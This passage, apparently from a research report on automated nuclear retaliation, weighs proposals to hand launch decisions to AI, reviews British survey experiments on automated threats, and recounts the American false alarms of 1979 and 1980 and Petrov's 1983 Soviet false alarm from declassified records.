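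Lowther and McGiffin (2019) made the best-known recent proposal for an American system in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were reducing the time available to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order. They cited an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. They also worried that Russia could use stealthy cruise missiles, which it already had, to destroy parts of the command system before a larger attack.

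Lowther and McGiffin saw drawbacks in all three of the remedies they considered that did not involve automation. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on trucks and trains, but it would have to accept that many Americans would die before it responded. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, but they called this contrary to American values. Or it could place fast weapons near its adversaries' borders and hope to frighten them into arms control, but this could fail if a single nuclear power refused to take part.

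Their other option was a command system based on artificial intelligence. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The system would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the launch. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), a news report on the proposal, described this as giving AI control over the launch button. The system would go further than Perimeter, as Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged, because it would assess the incoming attack itself and choose the response.

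They hedged the proposal, writing that the United States "may need" such a system and that AI's failures were numerous. They thought a narrow system would be easier to build than a general one that learns, because a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but nobody can fight repeated nuclear wars to train one. They expected AI to ease the time pressure only "to a small degree" by helping people detect attacks and choose among plans. They said their main concern was the shrinking decision time, whichever remedy the country chose.

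O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the new weapons had changed much less than advocates of automatic retaliation claimed. Over a long distance, a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more warning, although its target is harder to predict. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can threaten ports but not inland targets such as Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the headquarters of Strategic Command. Submarines had been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades, and the United States had responded by dispersing its leaders among several fixed and mobile sites.

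O'Brien also doubted that a computer could get reliable data in a war. Go players can see every stone on the board, but in a crisis an adversary will feed false information to the sensors. Once fighting starts, it may destroy the sensors and the communications that carry their data. A system that reacted strongly to such gaps could fire by mistake, and he asked how a system tolerant enough to ignore them would do any better than the people it replaced. He accepted AI for sorting intelligence and advising people, but he preferred to secure command with mobile command posts, in-flight refueling for the president's aircraft, and letters with orders that submarine crews would open if their government was gone.

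O'Brien has the stronger argument on long-range missiles. Stealthy cruise missiles are a harder case, since Blair also thought they could arrive undetected. But a computer that relies on a warning can save time only between detection and launch, so it cannot respond to a missile that the sensors miss. To respond to an undetected attack, a state needs forces that survive it or a machine that reacts to the explosions.

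The proposal also conflicts with the case for Perimeter, which is that a machine that waits for explosions gives people more time to question a warning. The system Lowther and McGiffin describe would act on the warning before anyone could question it.

### The Estonia experiments

No state is known to have tried to win a crisis with an automatic launch system, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with survey experiments in the United Kingdom. In their scenario, it is 2030, Vladimir Putin still rules Russia, and Russian troops have invaded Estonia, which the United Kingdom is bound to help defend as a fellow member of NATO. Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. The experiments compared three versions of the warning:

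- **Ambiguous:** Putin says that Russia's early-warning radars and satellites could detect such an attack, and he does not mention nuclear weapons.
- **Explicit, with Putin in control:** Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries.
- **Explicit and automated:** Putin makes the same threat, but AI systems will launch the weapon if the early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

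In both explicit versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that someone has switched the system on. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and rated their support for crossing it on a seven-point scale. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use one by mistake even if NATO didn't cross the line.

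The first study, in September 2023, had 800 British citizens. They all read the ambiguous version, and then about 400 read each explicit version. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 citizens and used milder wording. Participants in the first study had read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this phrase, and the matching sentence about Putin, because a real system might allow someone to override the computer. The third study, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 Members of Parliament. Because the sample was small, each MP read all the versions, with the two explicit ones in random order.

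Both citizens and MPs thought nuclear use more likely when the warning explicitly mentioned nuclear weapons. In the first study, 35 percent of citizens thought nuclear use more likely than not after the ambiguous warning, compared with 56 percent after an explicit one. Support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54 to 45 percent. The MPs' average estimate of the chance of nuclear use rose from 34.3 percent to about 39 percent. Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia, since they made citizens see it as more threatening and made them more willing to raise military spending and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons.

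The effect of automation is the difference between the two explicit threats:

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant change (38.5% and 39.1%) |
| Willingness to cross the line | Significantly lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
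| Expected chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant change (26.3% and 28.2%) |

Schwartz and Horowitz report p-values, which give the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if automation had no effect. Rough 95 percent intervals can be calculated from these. The 12.3-point rise in the first study has a p-value below .001, so its interval is about 5 to 20 points at its widest. The 9-point fall among MPs has a p-value of about .02, which gives an interval of roughly 1 to 17 points. Nine percent of 117 MPs is only ten or eleven people. In the first study, 20 percent of citizens were "strongly opposed" to crossing the line with automation, compared with 10.9 percent without it. With 400 people in each group, the interval for that gap is about 4 to 14 points.

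The studies found that automation affected citizens and MPs differently. Citizens found the automated threat more believable, but with the milder wording they were not clearly more willing to back down. MPs found it no more believable but were still more willing to back down. The simple formula cannot explain the MPs' answers, since their estimate of *p* hardly changed. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved. This would matter only if MPs disliked the uncertainty itself, because the formula uses only the average estimate. Another possible explanation is that MPs thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down before such an unusual threat. The experiments did not test either explanation.

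*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), an article for a wider audience, describes the effects as "meaningful but modest". That seems fair, with some large qualifications. The participants faced no real danger or deadline, and they answered on behalf of a country that others would lead in a real crisis. Their accident estimates are opinions about Russian technology, not evidence of how often such a machine would fail. The scenario also removed the main practical difficulty by having intelligence agencies confirm that the machine existed and was on.

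The experiments provide even less evidence about retaliation after a nuclear attack, which is the case most defenders of automation are concerned with. In the scenario, the machine protects a conquest by retaliating against conventional strikes. If the machine does help an aggressor keep Estonia, that supports the theory of commitment but gives little reason to expect fewer wars.

### Secrecy, proof, imitation and error

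An automatic retaliation system cannot deter rivals who have no idea it exists. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet device fails to deter because the Soviets have not yet announced it. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a state may gain something from deliberate ambiguity, since a rival who sees a reasonable chance that the system exists may become more cautious. This supports letting rivals suspect the system exists more than it supports keeping it secret. A better defense of secrecy is that a system meant to calm its owner can do so without publicity, but that is no longer an argument for deterrence.

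A state that announces an automatic retaliation system has to convince its rivals that the system is running and that nobody can stop it. In a game of chicken, the other driver can see a steering wheel thrown out of the window, but outsiders cannot see inside a launch program. A state will not publish the source code, because an enemy could search it for weaknesses. It also has a reason to bluff, because a false claim could bring the advantage without the danger. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could demonstrate the system, stake its leader's reputation on public statements, or make private statements to its rivals. Spies might also confirm the claim, and a state that told the truth once might be believed the next time. These measures could convince others that the system exists, but they would do less to show that it has no override, since an engineer could add one after the demonstration.

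Imitation is a more serious problem for threats like the one in the Estonia scenario. If two rivals both had machines that answer conventional attacks with nuclear weapons, a border clash could become a nuclear war even if neither government wanted to escalate. Two machines that respond only to nuclear explosions would not start a war with each other as long as both worked, because neither would launch first. But a mistaken launch by one would cause a real explosion, and the other would respond to it. Schwartz and Horowitz favor a treaty against automated launch, though they admit that verifying it may be impossible. They also want nuclear states to strengthen their second-strike forces, which would reduce the temptation to automate.

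Nobody can call back a ballistic missile that a machine has launched by mistake. A country can reduce this danger by switching the system on only in a crisis, making it wait for explosions as well as a loss of communications, and leaving the final step to an officer. Lowther and McGiffin note that Perimeter's designers meant it to operate only in the exceptional case where Soviet leaders feared losing control of their forces. Each of these precautions makes a mistake less likely, but it also gives an enemy more reason to hope that the retaliation will not come. That makes the threat less convincing than the one posed by Kahn's machine, which has none of these precautions.

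This conflict weakens the argument from commitment more than it weakens the argument from relief. Making a threat impossible to withdraw requires a machine that nobody can stop. A leader who only wants the confidence to wait can use a machine with a switch and an officer beside it, and he may not need a machine at all if his submarines are safe from attack.

Even then, if a mistaken launch and a deliberate attack would be equally destructive, automation is worthwhile only if it reduces the yearly chance of an attack, or of a hasty response to a false alarm, by more than the yearly chance that the machine will launch by mistake. The experiments don't measure either the reduction or the added risk.

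### What the disagreement depends on

People who see narrow machines as a danger, those who blame the weapons and their commanders, and those who defend automatic retaliation all accept that computers make mistakes. They disagree partly because they assume different answers to five questions.

- **What stopped the false alarms of the past?** If officers used knowledge that the computers lacked, replacing them with a machine would remove the main protection. If disagreement between sensors was enough, a machine could make the same comparison. And if leaders were calm only because relations happened to be calm, the credit belongs to politics.
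- **Has any state handed the launch decision to a machine?** A working example would show that governments are willing to do it, and its record would be evidence about the risk. Without one, both the doomsday machine and its supposed benefits remain largely theoretical.
- **How accurate can anyone show such a machine to be?** Defenders need evidence that it would almost never fire by mistake over decades of service. Real nuclear attacks, which would provide the best test, are fortunately not available.
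- **Do people really check what the machine reports?** If they usually accept it, a system with an officer at the end may be little safer than one without, and those who rely on human judgment have less to rely on.
- **What would one mistaken launch cost?** Defenders can accept a small risk of a limited disaster in return for fewer wars. It is much harder to accept the same risk if the disaster could end civilization.

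## The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Declassified American documents do much to settle what stopped a series of false alarms between October 1979 and June 1980. In some, sensors detected a real object and the system misjudged it. In the most serious, computers reported hundreds or thousands of missiles that no sensor had detected.

### Real objects that looked like an attack

One of the first warning radars, at Thule in Greenland, caused a false alarm in October 1960 when it picked up echoes from the rising Moon and the system reported a missile attack. A radar measures distance by timing its echoes. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, while one from a missile 3,000 miles away takes about a thirtieth of a second, so a radar can mistake a late echo of one pulse for a quick echo of a later one. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M.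 Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, people quickly understood that the report was false. They had no second kind of sensor to check it against, since the United States did not deploy its infrared warning satellites until about ten years later. The machine had only raised an alarm, which is the lowest of the four degrees of automation.

A similar mistake occurred on 3 October 1979. At four in the morning, the Pentagon's command center telephoned William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom reported later that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that a West Coast radar had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land off Oregon. The radar had detected part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit. Odom told Brzezinski that the call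 was "chilling" and had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes he had left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

In March 1980, real missiles caused an alarm when Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in training. Early in a missile's flight, computers can only estimate a "fan" of places where it might land, and one of these fans included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, recorded that Strategic Air Command (SAC) changed the readiness of its forces at 9:30 p.m. Two minutes later, the Pentagon convened a conference to assess the threat. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted airliner from which the president could direct a nuclear war, began to roll. The conference ended after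 five minutes, when the officers learned that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. The officers had needed more time to track the missiles, because satellites and radar could both correctly detect the launches, and agreement between them would not have ended the alarm.

### 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, data simulating a mass Soviet attack entered the live warning computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command. The computers automatically passed the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, as designed. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account for President Carter.

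NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, and the staff could not tell at once that they were false. But SAC and the Pentagon's command center also received data directly from some of the sensors. Within a minute, officers at both places had noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had not detected the missiles on the display. NORAD's staff began to have doubts at about the same time. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that would have brought in the president. Brown wrote that the officers conclusively dismissed the threat less than six minutes after the first alarm.

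NORAD launched ten fighters, and the airborne command post took off without the president or Brown. Brown told Carter that nobody activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Some popular accounts differ: Kimball (2019) wrote that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists says bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown's account is probably right on this point. He had reason to reassure Carter, but he was writing in secret to a president who could have checked, and seven months later he readily reported that bomber crews had started their engines during the 1980 alarm. Later writers may have confused the two alarms.

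Brown's timing is less certain. According to another posting by the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching. If so, NORAD took the warning seriously for longer than Brown told Carter. But NORAD briefers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start.

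According to all the documents, the computers raised and spread the alarm, and people decided which aircraft to move. The check that worked compared NORAD's display with data that had reached the other command centers by a separate route.

### A training tape or a software test

According to the National Security Archive, engineers were testing NORAD's new computer system, 427M, with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported instead that somebody at NORAD had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, which the Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. In March 1980 he was still unsure whether a person, the computer or both had been at fault.

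The two versions overlap, since the test software may well have been on a tape. A State Department cable to NATO allies said that part of a test tape had been transmitted by mistake. The versions differ on whether the fault was one person's, for loading the wrong tape, or the organization's, for deciding to run tests on the computer used to detect a nuclear attack. The second version fits the documents better, because NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm and had not received one for lack of funds.

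Brown told Carter that he had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without coordination and warning. Less than four months later, test data was mistaken for real data twice in two days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March, the computer of a new radar in California classified a simulated missile as real. On 6 March, an operator at a ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position during a satellite test, even though the organizers had warned everyone 72 hours ahead and kept a telephone line open between the participants. NORAD quickly recognized both errors, and no forces moved.

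Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the Americans could hardly fault him for worrying. Shulman wrote privately that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. The US government nevertheless called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" in its official reply.

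### The failed chip of 1980

On 28 May 1980, a different fault made SAC's warning display show 2,020 missiles for six seconds. The Pentagon's alternate command center also briefly showed missiles. The display cleared before anyone acted on it, and NORAD began to look for the cause.

The fault returned early on 3 June and lasted about half an hour. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, gives most of the timings below.

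| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 missiles, and the count soon jumps to 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles, apparently from the northern warning radars |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer convenes a first conference |
| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's display shows 220 intercontinental missiles that have all supposedly landed already |
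| 32 | The Pentagon ends the threat assessment conference |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

NORAD's own screens showed no missiles throughout, because their data came by a different route from the messages sent to the other centers. When SAC telephoned to ask about the missiles, the officers at NORAD did not know what their computer was sending out.

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the June alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee and reported their findings in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Air Force officers told them that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors reported nothing, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and the numbers differed from center to center.

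Even so, the airborne command post near Washington taxied into position for takeoff before an officer told the crew to wait, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Defense Department. A similar aircraft in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed up for several hours. Hart and Goldwater found that the Pentagon's duty officer had called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident, by making sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the procedure for such a conference included getting the Pacific command post ready to fly.

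NORAD then tried to reproduce the fault. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD talking paper, records that engineers restored the computers to their 3 June configuration and installed a "software trap" to catch the error. The error recurred at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, but the trap did not catch it. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and SAC again sent crews to start their engines. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the display, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (White House, 1980), a memo written the same day, adds that the airborne command post did not move this time.

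Reginald Bartholomew, a senior State Department official, saw little danger in this. In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack* (1980), he wrote that the computer had only a "burglar alarm function" and no direct role in a decision to retaliate. That description fits the first degree of automation, but in practice the computers came close to the second, at which a machine changes the readiness of forces. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of a missile attack, and he followed them even when he knew the data were ambiguous. Although he was a human in the loop, he was carrying out an if-then rule much as a program would have.

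The rule made sense because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape an attack, and starting their engines is easy to reverse. Sending the bombers to attack would have required further orders from senior commanders.

### Why the message checks missed the fault

NORAD sent a continuous stream of messages to the other command centers to test the lines. Each test message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. According to Brown, a small computer that prepared these messages began inserting random 2s among the zeros. A count of 000 could become 002 or 200, turning the test message into a valid attack warning.

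Investigators traced the fault to a chip that cost 46 cents. In the usual binary codes, the digits 0 and 2 differ by a single bit (0000 and 0010), so one faulty circuit could produce this pattern. A parity check can detect such an error. The sender adds an extra bit to make the number of 1s even, and the receiver rejects any message with an odd number. But the check fails if the faulty part changes the digit before the sender adds the extra bit, because the sender then calculates that bit from the wrong digit.

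The existing tests confirmed that the lines were open, but not that the numbers leaving NORAD matched those its main computer had calculated. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, blamed software that did not sufficiently check outgoing warnings. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) also describes a larger problem with the 427M system, which had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered NORAD to use standard military computers that were not designed for real-time work, so programmers had to write more complicated software to compensate.

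After the June alarms, NORAD and SAC made several changes:

- NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software until engineers could repair the main system.
- Programmers added parity checks and a stronger check on the whole message, along with software to compare each outgoing message with the data that went into it.
- Line tests no longer used the format of an attack warning, and NORAD got a display of everything it was sending out.
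- The command centers kept a voice line open so that officers could quickly identify a false display.
- SAC's duty officer would normally compare NORAD's warning with data straight from the sensors before he alerted the bombers.

In response to the 1979 fault, NORAD built a $16 million facility where engineers could test software away from the live computers.

Under SAC's new rule, crews will start their engines for false alarms less often, but they may also start later in a real attack. The officers had handled the false data well, but Senators Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" afterwards and asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data.

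Nobody fully proved that the chip was to blame. In July, Brown admitted to Carter in writing that engineers at NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark next to the sentence. In 1985, the GAO reported that false events had continued after the repairs and that the command centers' computers still did not all process data in the same way.

### When Brzezinski got his night call

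The most famous story about these alarms comes from Robert Gates, a former White House staff member who later became defense secretary. His 1996 memoir recounts what Brzezinski had told him. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States would have to retaliate. He did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

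Gates blamed exercise tapes for the false alarm, so the National Security Archive dated Odom's reported call to Brzezinski to 9 November 1979. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits better in some respects. The false displays began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time that day, and a count of 2,200 looks like the work of a machine inserting 2s. A note by Odom, which the National Security Archive quotes, shows that he listened to that night's conference call and found it "eerie", but not that he telephoned Brzezinski.

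Other details don't fit June. The figure of 250 contains a 5, and the exercise tapes were part of the November incident. Brzezinski may also have combined several nights in his memory, including Odom's own call at four in the morning in October 1979. If Brzezinski did receive the reported call, 3 June is the most likely date, but the only evidence for it here is a secondhand recollection from many years later.

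The date of Gates's story matters for judging how well the safeguards worked. Officers at the command posts say that on 3 June they recognized the data as false within minutes. If Gates's story is about that night, Brzezinski did not hear of their doubts until he was about to call the president.

### How common the alarms were

When a warning arrived, the command centers first held a missile display conference among their duty officers. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people. The final level, a missile attack conference, would include the president. Hart and Goldwater counted how often each type of conference took place.

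| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conference | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conference on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conference | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conference | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences averaged about four a day in 1979 and twelve a day in the first half of 1980. Not all of them were false alarms, because officers also held them when they moved or adjusted a sensor. The conferences on possible threats, which are a better measure of false alarms, took place about every five days in 1979 and every two to three days in early 1980. People at the lowest level, who did this work every week, therefore rejected most of the false warnings.

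Computer faults were much rarer than sensor readings that had to be checked. NORAD's staff estimated that a computer or communications fault sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept a count before June 1980. Yet such faults caused two of the four threat assessment conferences, on 9 November and 3 June. The old rocket and the Soviet training launch caused the other two.

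One of the earlier false alarms came on 21 June 1978, when a computer mistake at a radar site led to a seven-minute conference, as Odom (1978) told Brzezinski in *Daily Report Item*. The order in which the sensors reported was a useful check, because that radar was one of the last in the warning sequence and a real attack should already have set off other sensors.

### Brown's admission and assurance

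After the November alarm, Brown wrote that the warning system was "fundamentally sound" and that it corrected errors before they could spread dangerously. But in the Department of Defense memo of 7 June 1980, he told Carter that the latest failures "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and that he considered the situation "very serious". He also worried that people might ignore a real alarm after repeated false ones. He promised to be "brutally honest internally" while making repairs with as little publicity as possible.

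In the same memo he assured Carter that the safeguards would prevent any offensive action based on false information. He was more categorical in another memo that year, quoted by Time. He conceded that the automated parts of the system might produce misleading indications again, but promised there was "no chance" of irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data.

The alarms support the admission better than they do the second, stronger assurance. People stopped every one of them, even in 1980, when relations with Moscow were bad after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But there was no immediate crisis, and on the worst nights the officers had working satellites and radars that showed nothing. Scott Sagan pointed out that a false alert could have been more dangerous if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test. The Soviet training launch that alarmed the Americans came less than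 three months before the chip failed.

Brown credited the "human safeguards", but the officers relied heavily on a second source of data. A program could also have compared NORAD's display with the sensors, and SAC's duty officer is supposed to do much the same under its new rule. The officers' other two clues would have been harder to program, since somebody would have had to foresee displays that contradicted one another and followed no sensible pattern. NORAD's programmers did write a program to catch one known fault, but the program failed three days later.

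Odom thought the repairs addressed only part of the problem. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, written just after the June alarms, he urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission, because he did not think the military should review its own failures alone. He also wanted forces and command posts that could survive a large attack, so that the president could respond when he chose and "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

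## The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

In the worst American false alarms, officers could check a suspicious display against sensors that showed nothing. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov faced a harder problem, because a sensor had detected something real. Sunlight had reached an infrared detector on a warning satellite, and software classified it as the launch of American missiles. Petrov, whom newspapers later called the man who saved the world, judged the alarm to be false.

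### How the Oko satellites looked for missiles

Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a control center southwest of Moscow that received data from the Oko ("eye") satellite system. Soviet radars could give leaders at most about 15 minutes' warning. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the Soviet Union hoped satellites would extend this to about 30 minutes.

Each satellite followed a very elongated orbit of about 12 hours, with its lowest point about 600 kilometers above the Earth and its highest about 39,700 (Podvig 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*). (Forden and colleagues give 32,000 for the highest point, which is too low for a 12-hour orbit.) A satellite moves most slowly when farthest from the Earth, so each one lingered near its highest point, which once a day lay above northern Europe. From there it viewed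 the American missile fields at a slant, near the edge of the Earth's disk, so a missile that had climbed high enough appeared against dark space.

Sunlit clouds are bright in infrared, and a satellite looking straight down has to distinguish a rocket's exhaust from them. The exhaust is much easier to detect against dark space. Forden and colleagues also believe that the detectors registered only the narrow bands of infrared that hot water vapor and carbon dioxide emit. The same gases absorb these bands when they are cold, so the lower atmosphere should have blocked most of the sunlight reflected from the ground and low clouds. But it also hid a missile for the first minute or so of its flight.

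One satellite could watch the missile fields for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at least four satellites. The designers planned for up to nine, partly so that several could watch at once and sunlight would be less likely to blind them all. Seven were working in September 1983.

The system had entered full service only in 1982 and had a poor record. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried a device that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground. The system lost 11 of 31 satellites this way before engineers removed the devices in 1983.

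### Sunlight on high clouds

The satellite on watch that night, Cosmos 1382, was near the highest point of its orbit. Forden and colleagues found that a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base, a missile field in Montana, pointed to the sun. They think there were clouds high above Malmstrom, with little atmosphere between them and the satellite to absorb the light. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors, as a wet road does for a driver facing a low sun. As different clouds caught the light, the software reported one launch and then four more.

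The slanting view that usually kept out sunlight therefore made the reflection stronger that day. This illustrates Perrow's point that a safeguard can create a new kind of accident.

Forden and colleagues call their explanation a guess because they had no record of the clouds or the satellite's data. But later changes to the system support it. In 1984, the Soviet Union placed another warning satellite over the Atlantic, above a fixed point on the equator. Clouds that reflected sunlight towards one satellite would not reflect it towards the other at the same time. An official commission also reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting, and programmers rewrote it to filter out such reflections.

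### What Petrov saw and reported

Petrov was a 44-year-old engineer. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2019), he spent most of his time improving the warning system's software and regularly worked shifts in the control room. Chatham House, a research institute in London, adds that he was standing in for a sick colleague. A siren sounded, and a large red screen displayed "launch". After the further detections, the system raised its warning to "missile attack". Petrov's console rated the warning's reliability at 3, the highest level.

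The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. The satellite's visible-light image did not confirm a launch, but accounts differ on how much this meant. Chatham House says that poor weather prevented a visual check, in which case the image was not evidence either way. It also says that Petrov found matching readings from other Oko satellites, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation that depends on the exact position of one satellite. If the readings did match, this was weak evidence that they were correct, because the satellites shared a design and the same software processed their data.

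Petrov reported to the higher command post that the alarm was false. One reason, he told The Washington Post in 1999, was that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." His training had led him to expect a massive attack. Such a small number was a good reason to doubt that the United States was trying to disarm the Soviet Union in one blow, but a weaker reason to rule out an attack altogether, because an attacker might begin by exploding a few missiles high above the country to blind its radars.

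He also distrusted the new system, and the reliability figure increased his doubts because he thought the system could not technically reach the highest level in those conditions. He did not believe the United States would attack without warning, even though relations were very bad. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard.

Soviet radars could detect a missile from Montana only in roughly the second half of its half-hour flight. Petrov had ten minutes to decide, according to Russia Matters, and for most or all of that time the radars would have shown nothing even in a real attack. The lack of radar confirmation was therefore weak evidence at first, though many accounts, including Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016), give it as another reason for his decision. It became strong evidence only later. *Alert showed 5 US nukes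 inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) reports that Petrov relaxed about 23 minutes after his decision, when the missiles should have landed and nothing had happened.

Petrov later said he had thought the odds that the attack was real were 50/50. By all accounts, he still reported a false alarm without qualification, so his superiors heard more certainty than he remembered having. If he had reported those odds, they would have had a warning rated at the highest reliability and an expert who could not say whether it was wrong.

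Almost everything known about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave at least 15 years later. The Americans wrote memos about their false alarms within hours or days, but almost no Soviet documents on such incidents are available. The incident became public only in the early 1990s, through the memoirs of Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile defense forces. Votintsev's account supports the basic story, but he was not in the room with Petrov. Petrov's logbook would have been the best record of the night, but investigators criticized him for not writing down the details at the time, and he received a reprimand for errors in it.

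Petrov thought the investigators wanted to blame him for faults in the equipment. He told an interviewer in 2004 that if he had been decorated, somebody would have had to take the blame for the alarm, above all the system's designers. His account fits Sagan's explanation of why nuclear organizations learn too little from accidents.

### What a plainer display might have changed

The satellite had measured a flash of infrared light. The software compared the flash with the pattern its programmers expected from a rocket, and the screen displayed only the conclusion, "launch". The reliability figure probably described how well the signal fitted that pattern. It could not account for other causes of the pattern if the programmers had not thought of them.

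A plainer display might have shown five bright spots near Malmstrom, the satellite that had detected them, and the position of the sun. This would have given the duty officer an obvious reason to consider reflected sunlight. Instead, the display showed a conclusion, "launch", and he had to work out from it what the satellite had measured.

Petrov knew the software and already doubted it, so such a display would probably have helped him less than it would have helped most officers, especially those prone to automation bias. But measurements take longer to interpret than a single word, and an officer in a hurry might explain away a real attack. Showing both the measurements and the software's conclusion could have partly avoided this problem.

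### What the Soviet Union required before a launch

Petrov could not launch anything. The fullest account of what would have had to happen next comes from Pavel Podvig, a physicist who studies Russian nuclear forces. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. The satellite center sends its warning to the command post of the early-warning army. From there it goes to the Air Defense Forces and then to the General Staff, which directs the whole military.
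2. If the General Staff's command center considers the warning valid, its duty officer sets up a conference call with the country's political and military leaders.
3. If the leaders agree, they send a "preliminary command". In peacetime, the equipment is physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command makes it able to do so without launching anything.
4. The General Staff waits for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on the country's territory.
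5. The leaders can then order a launch, or decide not to retaliate.

Nobody outside the system knows exactly who had to join the call. Podvig thinks it had to include the defense minister, the chief of the General Staff, and the General Secretary, who led the country. He is almost certain that the General Secretary could not order a launch alone, the way an American president can.

In Podvig's account, the first alarm in 1983 apparently went to the General Staff automatically, and Petrov's assessment followed. Sweeney writes instead that Petrov decided not to notify his superiors, which may be a confused way of saying that he never told them an attack was under way. Podvig's version is more plausible, because Petrov's account suggests that the General Staff was calling him for information. If so, Petrov could not have kept the alarm from his superiors, but he could influence whether they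 believed it.

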